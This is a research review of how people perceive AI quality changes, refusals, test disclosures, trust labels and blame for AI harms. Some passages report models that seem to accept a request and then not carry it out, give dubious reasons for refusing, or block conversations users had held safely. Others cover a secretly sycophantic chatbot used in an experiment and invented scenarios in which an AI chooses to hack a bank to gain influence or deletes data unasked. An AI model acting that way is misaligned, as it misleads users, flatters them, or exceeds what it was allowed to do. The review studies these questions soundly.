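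But Claude users who complained in August and September 2025 were right that there was a problem. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the company's investigation and repairs. More complaints followed in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in its coding agent and related products.

| When it began | What changed | Did Anthropic intend it? | When it ended |
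|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Faults in the systems that run the models | No | September 2025 |
| March 4, 2026 | Claude Code reasoned less by default | Yes, to shorten long waits | April 7 |
| March 26, 2026 | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | No | April 10 |
| April 16, 2026 | An instruction told Claude to write shorter answers | It intended the brevity but not the loss of quality | April 20 |

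The 2025 faults in Claude were easy to mistake for bad luck. Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that one of them affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for almost a month. Two people could therefore have honestly disagreed about whether Claude had become worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three problems: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have.

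Some users thought Anthropic was cutting quality on purpose to save money. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this. But its dates for the faults match the complaints, and it probably wouldn't have invented the embarrassing admission that the faults went unnoticed internally for too long. The available records suggest that faults caused the decline and contain no evidence that Anthropic lowered quality deliberately.

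In the 2026 case, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had knowingly chosen a default setting that scored slightly lower in its own tests. It announced the change inside the product and let users reverse it. Its denial is accurate if "model" means the parameters, but many users don't distinguish the model from the product, and to them a deliberate decision had made Claude worse.

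The faulty update had passed human and automated reviews, though people might also naturally assume that Anthropic must have known about the bug. Two unrelated experiments hid the problem from staff, some of whom were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems users reported at first, and the company credited those reports with helping it find the causes.

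Users of Fable 5 had better grounds for suspecting deliberate, hidden weakening. Anthropic's launch announcement promised to notify users whenever a request about hacking, biology or chemistry went to a weaker model. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the 319-page system card disclosed a further limit, which users wouldn't see, on some requests about developing advanced AI. He says those requests would go to a less capable model, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* describes a plan to degrade Fable's own performance.

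AI researchers protested, and within days Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limit visible. The system card had disclosed the limit, so this wasn't strictly a silent update, but that would have made no practical difference to someone who hadn't read the card.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Users sometimes object just as strongly to a change a company makes openly. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. The backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. When it moved to retire the model in early 2026, people protested again under the hashtag #keep4o.

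*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found two main reasons for the protests over GPT-4o's removal. Some people had built their work around the model and saw losing it as a step backward. Others thought of it as a companion and felt grief or betrayal. Losing the choice of model helped turn these separate grievances into a campaign about fairness.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes Japanese and English comments that express the same wish for a choice of model. A Japanese-speaking user who had cried all morning asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. An English-speaking user who thought the new version reasoned badly wanted the old one as an option.

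*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the campaign by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o and opinions of OpenAI's response together accounted for 30%. Other themes included OpenAI's use of routing and safety mechanisms, the length of notice before a withdrawal, and whether a replacement was ready. These users had views on how a company should retire a model, a part of the release process that polls rarely cover. But people who post under a protest hashtag have already decided to object, so the posts can't show how many ChatGPT users minded.

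Protesters often called the newer models "cold" or "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested and rejected the claim that these models had lost empathy. The protesters may still have noticed a real difference, because a test of empathy can miss changes in humor or in the subjects a model will discuss, and someone used to one model's manner may find any other cold.

### How people explain refusals

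Many users experience a change in safety rules as a refusal. After the launch of GPT-5.1, a Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* complained that safety updates were "blocking conversations I've had safely for months" and blamed a recent decision by the company. Studies that ask ordinary users to explain refusals are hard to find, but research on the refusals themselves helps show which explanations are plausible.

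*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examined how models respond to questions about political figures. Some refusals were error messages, some were stock replies, and the models composed the rest. Two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused most often in Russian, which gives some support to users who suspect deliberate political limits. But in some apparent refusals the model had only said that it didn't know the politician, and a user who took one of these for censorship would be mistaken.

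The reason a chatbot gives for refusing a request may not explain why it refused. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models cited the length of a text, content policy, misinformation or legal risk. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals, but GPT-5 did so in 5.2%. The researchers treat these reasons as language that models have learned to use when refusing, and found some of them dubious. GPT-5 also sometimes appeared to accept a request and then didn't carry it out. A user might not recognize this as a refusal and might think the model had become lazy or less capable.

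Users are less likely to wrongly blame a safety rule for a poor answer if they see a notice whenever a request is blocked. Anthropic promised such a notice for every blocked request when it brought Fable 5 back.

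## How information about testing changes trust

When a chatbot tells a user that it has blocked a request, the user learns a little about its safeguards. Companies and outside bodies can tell people much more through test results, certification labels, technical reports and warnings. Whether this information helps depends on whether it changes people's trust by the right amount.

### What trust consists of

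Lee and See define trust in an automated system as the attitude that it will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) uses this well-known definition. Trust in this sense differs from reliance, which is a behavior. For example, someone with no doctor nearby may follow a chatbot's medical advice without trusting it much.

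Researchers commonly look for three beliefs behind trust in an organization: that it can do the job (ability), that it cares about the people who depend on it (benevolence), and that it is honest and keeps its word (integrity). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) names all three in discussing trust in government, and they also apply to AI developers. A company may be able to test a model thoroughly but not care enough about its users to delay a profitable launch. A company that tests a model and hides a bad result lacks integrity.

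People can also trust a system without trusting its maker. A student may find ChatGPT reliable for checking grammar and still think OpenAI would cut corners to beat a rival. The reverse also happens, as when someone trusts a company but wants to wait a few months before using its newest model.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system or company is. People who trust a system too much accept its bad answers, and people who trust it too little reject good ones. So an experiment in which a label raises trust shows only that the label persuades people. To show that the label informs them, the experiment would have to find that trust rises for reliable systems and falls for unreliable ones.

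### How much a passed test should count

Suppose a careful reader is 50% confident that a new model is safe, and then learns that it passed a safety test. Suppose also that 200 such models take the test, and 100 of them are safe. (All the figures here are invented, and dividing models into safe and unsafe is a simplification.) If the test is lenient, 95 of the safe models pass, but so do 60 of the unsafe ones. Of the 155 models that pass, about 61% are safe. A demanding test also passes 95 of the safe models but only 10 of the unsafe ones, so about 90% of the models that pass are safe.

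| Test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 61% | 11% |
| Demanding | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% | 5% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *c* is the reader's confidence beforehand, *s* the share of safe models that pass and *u* the share of unsafe models that pass, her confidence after a pass should be:

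*c* × *s* / (*c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *u*)

Safe models do equally well on both tests, so the whole difference comes from *u*, the share of unsafe models that pass. An announcement that a model "passed its safety tests" leaves this number out. A developer could estimate it by deliberately making some models unsafe and counting how many pass the same test, then publish the result.

A reader who doesn't know which test the company used might consider a lenient test and a demanding one equally likely. Her confidence should then rise to about 73%, which is too high if the test was lenient and too low if it was demanding. But if she reasons that companies choose their own tests and prefer to pass them, her confidence should be closer to 61%.

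By contrast, a failure on even the lenient test in this example should cut her confidence from 50% to 11%, because safe models hardly ever fail it. People who react much more strongly to a reported failure than to a reported pass may therefore be reasoning well.

How confident people should be after a test also depends on how confident they were before it. Someone who begins at 20% should rise only to 28% after a pass on the lenient test, while someone who begins at 90% should rise to 93%, so they still disagree after learning the same thing. Further passes would bring them closer together. Five passes on independent lenient tests would justify about as much confidence as one on the demanding test, but five passes on versions of the same lenient test would justify much less.

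### Trust in the developer

Most people can't see how demanding a test was, so they may rely on their opinion of the company that ran it. In the mid-2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, 1,099 US adults said whether they trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". Bullock and colleagues scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and report an average of 3.19 with a standard deviation of 2.40. Because there were only three possible answers, these figures imply that about 49% said no, 22% said yes and 29% weren't sure.

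That question is mostly about benevolence. Another, about ability, asked whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. The published table gives an average of 4.84, but it gives the same average and standard deviation for a question about governments' power to regulate AI, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. The combined score for trust in the industry implies an average of about 3.4 for this question, which would mean that "no" led "yes" by around 20 percentage points. Controlling every future version is a hard standard, and a respondent could think highly of OpenAI's engineers and still doubt that anyone can meet it.

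The same people rated their trust in AI companies at 3.42 out of 7 and their trust in large language models at 3.99. The questions used different scales, so the gap may not mean much, but it is consistent with some people trusting the product more than its maker. Trust in the industry and trust in AI technologies usually go together, with a correlation of 0.67. A survey can't show whether people trust the companies because their products work or trust the products because they like the companies.

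If about half of Americans doubt that developers put safety first, a developer's report that its model passed a test may do little to reassure them, though an independent label might do more.

### Labels and seals

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tried this with 302 adults in Switzerland. They used the Digital Trust Label, an existing mark that a company can get by passing an outside audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants chose one high-stakes use of AI to rate, such as a medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as a music recommendation. After learning about the label, they rated both uses again, imagining that the AI had earned it.

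With the label, average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Even then, participants trusted AI less for high-stakes uses such as diagnosis than they had trusted it for low-stakes uses such as music before they knew about the label.

The study had no control group, so the label may not account for the entire rise. Participants had just read about the label and rated how important its criteria were, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Some may have raised their second rating for that reason, or because they had been thinking about the subject for longer.

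A label also covers only what its auditors checked. In 12 interviews before the survey, people noticed that the label included no measure of accuracy, and some worried that it could lead to "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 understood what "security" covered, but only two understood "fair user interaction". In the survey, 81% said they would rather use an AI that had the label, but 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI.

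*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a label with three levels, like a traffic light. One hundred German speakers rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants that carried a red, yellow or green label, or none. Trust, intention to use the product and the price people would pay all rose from red to yellow to green. Because Pfeuffer paired labels and products at random, this is good evidence that the labels, rather than the products, caused the differences. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust.

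Participants trusted an unlabeled product about as much as one with a yellow light, which makes sense if they assumed that an unrated product was probably average. A company with a poor product would therefore be trusted more with no label than with an accurate red one, so a voluntary scheme might attract only companies that expect a green light.

Pfeuffer described the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI to the participants but didn't tell them what a product had to do to earn each color. They trusted a green light without knowing how hard it was to get, and people who read that an AI model passed a test don't know how hard the test was either. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted green products more, and red products less, than the others did.

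The colors didn't change what people thought of the invented brands. Perhaps people do judge a product and its maker separately, but participants saw each brand only once, and many probably didn't remember which color went with it.

#### Certificates and proofs for a financial adviser

Tausch and colleagues tested formal verification, a much stronger form of assurance than any label. It uses mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property for every possible input, whereas testing tries only a sample of inputs. For an automated investment adviser, the property might be that a customer who wants to avoid risk always gets a low-risk portfolio. A computer program translates the adviser and the property into logic, then either confirms that the property always holds or finds a case where it fails. In the earlier calculation, *u* would be zero for a valid proof, because no system without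 the property could pass.

The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an adviser. Each person saw one of four advisers, chosen at random: software with no information on quality checks, software certified by TÜV (an organization that Germans know for inspecting cars), software with a mathematical proof, or a certified human.

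| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | How well people felt they understood it (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no information on checks | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Software, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Software, mathematically proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

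Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. Given these results and groups of about 130 people, either one is unlikely to increase trust by more than about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Average investment in the software rose slightly with the level of assurance, but chance could easily explain the differences.

The proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better. Much of this feeling may have been mistaken, because they had learned that somebody had proved something about the software, but little about how it chose investments. A company that publicizes its safety tests could likewise make customers feel that they know how the product behaves.

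Participants then learned how their imaginary investment had done over five years. Half had gained 10% a year and half had lost 3% a year. The result changed their trust far more than the certificate or the proof had, even though the researchers had told them that the market was partly responsible. A single five-year result is weak evidence about an adviser because it depends heavily on the market.

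#### Why the results differ

Scharowski and Pfeuffer showed each participant AI with and without a label, whereas each person in the adviser study saw only one product. A label may therefore have more effect on customers comparing several products in a shop than on someone who already uses one chatbot. The wording could also explain the difference, because Tausch and colleagues told people that the TÜV certificate didn't ensure that the software worked correctly. This caveat was accurate, but real labels usually leave it out.

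*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, describes a study in which 644 participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification raised their trust and made them less watchful before they began, but the effect faded once they had used the system and could see how reliable it was. If that is right, labels matter most for products people haven't tried. Experience can also mislead, as it did for the users who probed a chatbot and trusted it more even after finding faults.

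Who issues the label seems to matter as well. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't change trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. This second result is a correlation, and people who trust institutions may be more trusting in general. Participants wanted formal verification more than any other kind of seal, though they understood it least.

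People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves. One wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Another cared mainly that the result was correct.

A company can also call its own product trustworthy without an outside check. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) compared how the two labels affected people's views of AI in cars. "Trustworthy" made the AI seem easier to use than "reliable" did, and led people to trust it more in the way they trust one another. The choice of label made no clear difference to how people judged specific situations or how positive they felt about the technology. Because the study tested two favorable labels only against each other, it doesn't show how either compares with no label.

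### System cards and lay readers

No experiment appears to have measured how ordinary people's trust changes when they are given a system card or a model card, a shorter document in which developers describe a model's purpose, design and performance. Scharowski and colleagues argue that such documents suit experts and regulators, and that most users lack the knowledge to judge a system from them. Those users must then depend on someone else to read the documents and report the outcome.

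Even a short summary might go unread. One interviewee in Scharowski and colleagues' study said of the label's four criteria, "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah", and said she often skipped such messages. Another wanted to know who had created the label, who awarded it and how it protected her data. A good summary would have to serve both, perhaps with one line that anyone can understand and a link to the details.

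The calculation about passed tests suggests that that line should state how often unsafe models also pass. To check whether readers would use this number, researchers could randomly divide people into three groups and tell all of them that a model had passed a safety test. One group would hear nothing else. The second would learn that 60 in 100 unsafe models also pass the test, and the third that 10 in 100 do. If readers used the information well, the third group would be far more confident than the second that the model was safe. If those two groups gave much the same answers, publishing the number wouldn't help the public unless somebody explained it.

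Such an explanation could be short. In the trial on prescription drugs, a couple of sentences about what approval means changed many people's choices. But those people were choosing between two drugs, and someone reading about a single chatbot may have nothing to compare it with.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Many chatbots carry a short warning that they can make mistakes. The best recent evidence on whether warnings work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had secret instructions to take their side. The researchers assigned each person at random to see one of three banners above the chat, or none:

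- a statement that the chatbot is AI and not human;
- a warning that it may agree with users even when they are wrong;
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered trust slightly. Moral trust, which is close to benevolence and integrity, fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the short warning and 0.16 with the long one. Trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 with both. With a drop of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who had seen the warning would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who hadn't only about 55% of the time.

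Neither warning clearly changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologize and make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings affect what people think of an AI more than how it influences them. The data support this conclusion well for willingness to make amends, where the estimated effects were close to zero. The support is weaker for people's belief that they were right, which the warnings lowered by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 drop in performance trust. The drop in trust probably isn't due to chance, while the drops in belief could be, but the effects may be about the same size.

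Because every participant used the sycophantic chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the warnings improved calibration. The same banner might lower trust just as much in a chatbot that gives honest criticism, and people would then be wrong to trust it less. One standard warning on all of a company's models doesn't help users tell them apart.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) makes the bolder claim that disclaimers can increase trust because people take them as a sign of honesty. In this small, exploratory study, 52 respondents, mostly men and mostly with master's degrees, gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position made no statistically significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

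That question had a serious flaw. People answered it even for paragraphs without a disclaimer, rating the missing disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average. The highest average, for bold disclaimers, was only 3.40. Respondents were evidently reporting something other than the effect of a warning they had read.

The claim about increased trust rests on written comments, including one from a respondent who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Some people probably do react that way, but the results don't compare average trust in paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, so they can't show that disclaimers made people overconfident. Todkar also suggests that people had learned to ignore banners, because the banner on AI paragraphs scored 3.11 for influence. The score without any disclaimer was 3.12, and that difference is too small to support or contradict the suggestion.

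Even a disclaimer that doesn't change trust may affect how people judge the company later, because some people see it as an attempt to shift the blame to users.

### Descriptions of what AI is

People also base their trust on general descriptions of AI that don't mention testing. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two experiments in which people without a background in computer science watched either a video of under five minutes or no video. One video explained how language models work as machines, another presented them as useful tools, and a third presented them as companions. The researchers assigned the videos at random, which lets them identify the videos' effects.

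In the first experiment, 470 people rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. A second experiment nine months later found the same pattern. But trust in what the models write was lowest among people who saw the companion video (4.31 out of 7) and highest among those who saw the tool video (4.77).

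The second experiment, with 604 people, also measured reliance. Participants read answers from an invented model called Theta to eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then answered the questions themselves. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, an answer might contain the claim that diving there is possible, followed by a statement that it has been completely banned.

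Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. They agreed with its wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones, which isn't surprising, because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer for themselves. Participants did notice contradictions, agreeing with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of inconsistent ones. The drop was larger among people who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

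The machine video therefore seems to have improved calibration a little. It made people more careful with answers that had a visible fault without making them less willing to accept the others. A similar explanation of how tests work might help people spot a weak safety claim, but nobody appears to have tried it. It wouldn't help with a consistent but false claim, just as the video didn't protect people from Theta's consistent errors.

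Cheng and colleagues covered a longer period, collecting Americans' metaphors for AI between May 2023 and August 2024. They used software to score each metaphor for warmth, meaning how friendly and well-meaning it made AI sound, and for competence. These measures are close to benevolence and ability. Over the period, warmth rose by 41% while competence fell by 8%.

People whose metaphors for AI suggested more warmth or competence also reported more trust in it. So did people who compared it to a brain or a god, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. Demographics, survey date and use of AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust in AI. Adding the type of metaphor and its scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21%.

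The scoring was rough. For example, the software rated "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such errors probably partly average out over almost 12,000 answers, but a single score is weak evidence about the person who wrote the metaphor.

Cheng and colleagues make clear that these results are correlations. The link with trust also comes from comparing different people, so the rise in warm metaphors doesn't establish that trust rose too. Someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already like and trust it. The video experiments give some support to this explanation, because people trusted what AI wrote less when researchers presented it as a companion than when they presented it as a tool.

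## Whom people blame when an AI system causes harm

When an AI system causes harm, people judge what somebody should have done beforehand, so their beliefs about testing can affect whom they blame. In the restaurant case from the June 2026 experiment on testing, for example, the customer who had an allergic reaction might blame the chatbot, the restaurant, the company that built the model, or herself for not asking a waiter.

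### How people arrive at blame

In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe set out the steps of their Path Model of Blame. A person notices that something has violated a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, she may be angry or sad, but she has nobody to blame. If an agent did, she asks whether the agent meant to. For an intentional act, blame depends on the agent's reasons; for example, self-defense reduces it and greed increases it.

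Most AI accidents involve unintended harm. According to the Path Model, people blame an agent for unintended harm only if they believe or assume that it had both a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so. The duty may come from the agent's role, and the ability includes being able to foresee the harm.

People usually decide whether an agent had a duty to prevent harm before they judge whether it was able to, because deciding on duty requires knowing little more than the agent's role. Judging ability takes more information, such as what the agent knew and which tools it had. But Malle and colleagues point out that knowledge can also strengthen a duty, since someone who knows about a risk may have to take special care. A safety test can therefore affect blame both by helping a developer prevent harm and by giving it knowledge that people may expect it to act on.

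| What someone believes the developer did | Should it have prevented the harm? | Could it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tested well and found nothing | Yes, as the maker of the product | Probably not, because it couldn't foresee the fault |
| Tested too little | Yes, and it should have looked harder | Yes, if a better test would have found the fault |
| Found the fault and released the model anyway | Yes, all the more because it knew | Yes, by repairing the model or delaying the release |
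| Got the model approved by a government office | Yes, but the office shares the duty | Perhaps, but the office should have caught the fault too |

According to the Path Model, whom people blame depends on what they think testing can do. The examples here are predictions from the model, not experimental results. Someone who believes that testing can eliminate all flaws will take any accident as proof that the developer tested badly. Someone who thinks that programmers wrote the chatbot's answers might consider a harmful answer intentional and ask about the company's motives instead of its tests.

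Malle and colleagues found little direct research on duty, because most experiments use cases in which the agent obviously had one. There is more research on ability. In one experiment, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to putting on seat belts as a precaution. News coverage might have a similar effect if it mentions a test that an AI company could have run.

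*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared how much people blamed a person, a company and a robot, and found that blame depended mainly on whether the agent knew it was causing harm. A developer that releases a model with a known fault knows only that harm is possible, but the result suggests that people will want to find out what the developer knew.

Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, examined whether people's views on causation, control and foreseeability predicted how much they blamed those involved in a negligent accident. Only their views on causation did. If blame for AI accidents works the same way, beliefs about testing will affect blame only if they change who people think caused the harm.

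### An AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of one invented crime. British and American participants read that a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank, causing millions of dollars in losses, after an ordinary user set the events in motion. They rated how much each party was to blame from 0 to 100. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so participants could blame every party heavily.

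In the first study, 50 people read that Henry had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had chosen on its own to hack. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Henry 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses (80 against 42) and had been better able to foresee them (68 against 38). They most often explained their ratings by mentioning intention and foresight, then the AI's autonomy.

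The second study, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions. When Henry explicitly told the AI to break into the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. In another version, the AI chose the goal as well as the means, after inferring that money would increase its influence. The ratings were almost the same as when the AI misread a request and chose only the means. People seem to have cared mainly about who decided to commit the crime.

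In the third study, the AI gave the instructions and Henry did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, his blame rating was 87 and the AI's was 57. When the AI asked only for money and hacking was Henry's idea, his rating was 94 and the AI's was 26. Henry was therefore blamed more for following an order to hack (87) than the AI had been earlier for following the same order (47). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse than an AI.

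The fourth study added the developer:

| Study | Who chose to hack the bank | What participants learned about the developer | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI | Nothing | 45 | 78 | Not asked |
| 2 | The user | Nothing | 87 | 47 | Not asked |
| 2 | The AI | Nothing | 50 | 74 | Not asked |
| 4 | The user | It found the danger in testing and released the AI anyway | 88 | 49 | 78 |
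| 4 | The AI | It did too little security testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In the version where Henry chose to hack the bank, participants read that the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but that the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack the bank, they read that the developer had done too little security testing by the standards of the time, and that experts thought the developer could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. Neither version described a developer that tested well and acted on the results.

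People blamed the developer heavily in both versions. When the AI had chosen to hack the bank, they blamed the developer more than the AI, although the developer was further removed from the theft. This is good evidence that people don't excuse a company just because its product acted on its own.

However, the two ratings for the developer, 78 and 82, don't show that people consider ignoring a warning about as bad as failing to test, because the stories also differed in what Henry had done. A criminal user may have drawn some blame away from the developer and hidden a harsher reaction to the ignored warning. The foresight ratings differed clearly, with 81 for the developer that had found the danger and 62 for the one that had tested too little. Under the Path Model, a developer that neglects its tests may foresee less and still deserve as much blame, because it had a duty to look for the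 danger.

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that bringing in the developer lowered people's judgments of the user but not of the AI, though their data don't clearly show that it affected the user more. They base this conclusion on the cases in which the AI chose to hack the bank. Blame for the user fell from 50 in the second study to 36 in the fourth, a statistically significant drop, while blame for the AI fell from 74 to 68, which chance could explain. The difference between the two drops wasn't statistically significant.

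The stories also differed in other ways. Participants in the second study read that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign, a detail left out of the first and fourth studies. In the first study he received 45, and a drop from 45 to 36 between groups of this size could easily be chance. However, only participants in the fourth study read that Henry had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have increased his blame. Including a developer in the story may well reduce blame for the user, but a fair test would change nothing else.

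The fifth study gives another reason for caution. Its story had no developer, but it split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack the bank, participants gave the tool a blame rating of 79, the language model 70 and Henry, the user, only 28. Blame for the user may therefore fall whenever a story includes more parties or explains more about how the AI worked.

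### The company that builds the AI and the company that uses it

None of the bank stories included a separate deployer, and the June 2026 experiment combined the developer and the deployer into a single option. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) separated them by describing West Medical, a hospital that used another company's AI to assess emergency patients.

Participants blamed the developer most when the AI discriminated between patients. Whether a patient was harmed had more effect on how much they blamed the hospital. Perhaps people think bias comes from how a company builds an AI, while keeping patients safe is the hospital's job. If so, they will probably blame the developer for a missing bias test and the hospital for not testing the AI on its own cases. The researchers also found that people assign fewer duties to an AI system than to its developer or user.

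The Path Model helps explain how people can blame an AI. Malle and colleagues apply it only to agents that can understand norms and adjust their behavior to them, and many people would deny that a chatbot can do either. Yet in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, people blamed AI and human advisers to a similar degree. The researchers think this may be because people start by asking who or what caused the outcome.

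### Where blame goes when the AI can't bear it

An AI system can't be a defendant in an American court or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom jurors would blame instead when they might otherwise blame the AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, who each judged two of four invented cases: a kidnapping faked with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

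The mock jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then learned that the AI wasn't a legal person and divided the fault again among the remaining three. Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and the deployer as one party, because companies normally settle their shares of liability by contract.

Of the 190 people who passed a reading check on both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. People blamed the AI in about a quarter of individual verdicts, and did so much more often in the two cases where the deployer had helped cause the harm (40% and 37%) than in the other two (16% and 10%). People who thought of their everyday AI systems as more human-like were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

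Some jurors who blamed the AI may have been thinking of a faulty product. Their comments suggest that they thought of the AI in different ways. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. This juror treated the AI more like an employee who had acted alone. Another gave the AI only 20% for repeating confidential text, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". This juror saw the AI's behavior as a result of training, which depends on what the company did before release.

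#### Why the estimate runs from 27% to 73%

When jurors could no longer blame the AI, part of its share often went to the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and estimate that it happened in 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. A hypothetical juror shows why the range is so wide. She first gives the victim 20%, the deployer 40%, the user 20% and the AI 20%. After learning that the AI can't bear any fault, she raises each remaining share by a quarter, giving the victim 25%, the deployer 50% and the user 25%.

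| Party | Her first answer | If the deployer took over the AI's whole share | If all three shares grew in proportion | Her second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Deployer | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| User | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| AI | 20% | None | None | None |

If the deployer ought to answer for everything its AI does, it should have received 60% of the blame. It received only 50%, so half of the AI's 20% went to the victim and the user. By this standard, some of the AI's share went to someone other than the deployer in 71 of 97 verdicts (73%).

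But the juror may not have moved any blame deliberately. She originally gave the deployer twice as much fault as the user, and she still does. Dividing each of the three original shares by 0.8 makes them add up to 100% again and produces exactly her second answer. By this standard, she has leaked nothing. If she had given the victim 30%, the deployer 40% and the user 30%, however, the deployer would have fallen short by both standards. That happened in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. (The calculation doesn't work for the two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault.)

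The better figure depends on whether the AI's share is treated like an employee's or like that of a defendant who can't pay. An American employer is usually liable for an employee's whole share, which favors 73%. When a defendant can't pay, American courts commonly divide the unpaid share among the other defendants in proportion, which favors 27%. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to either view.

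Even the 27% may overestimate deliberate shifting, because people who divide 100% twice seldom give identical answers. The researchers ignored very small changes, but a juror might easily move five points for no reason. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by asking another group to divide the fault twice with the AI on the list both times.

An injured person could lose money if jurors shift blame from the company to her or to the user. Any blame they shift to her reduces her compensation. If they shift it to the user, she may be awarded the money but never receive it, because users usually have less money than companies.

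#### What the jurors show about the Path Model

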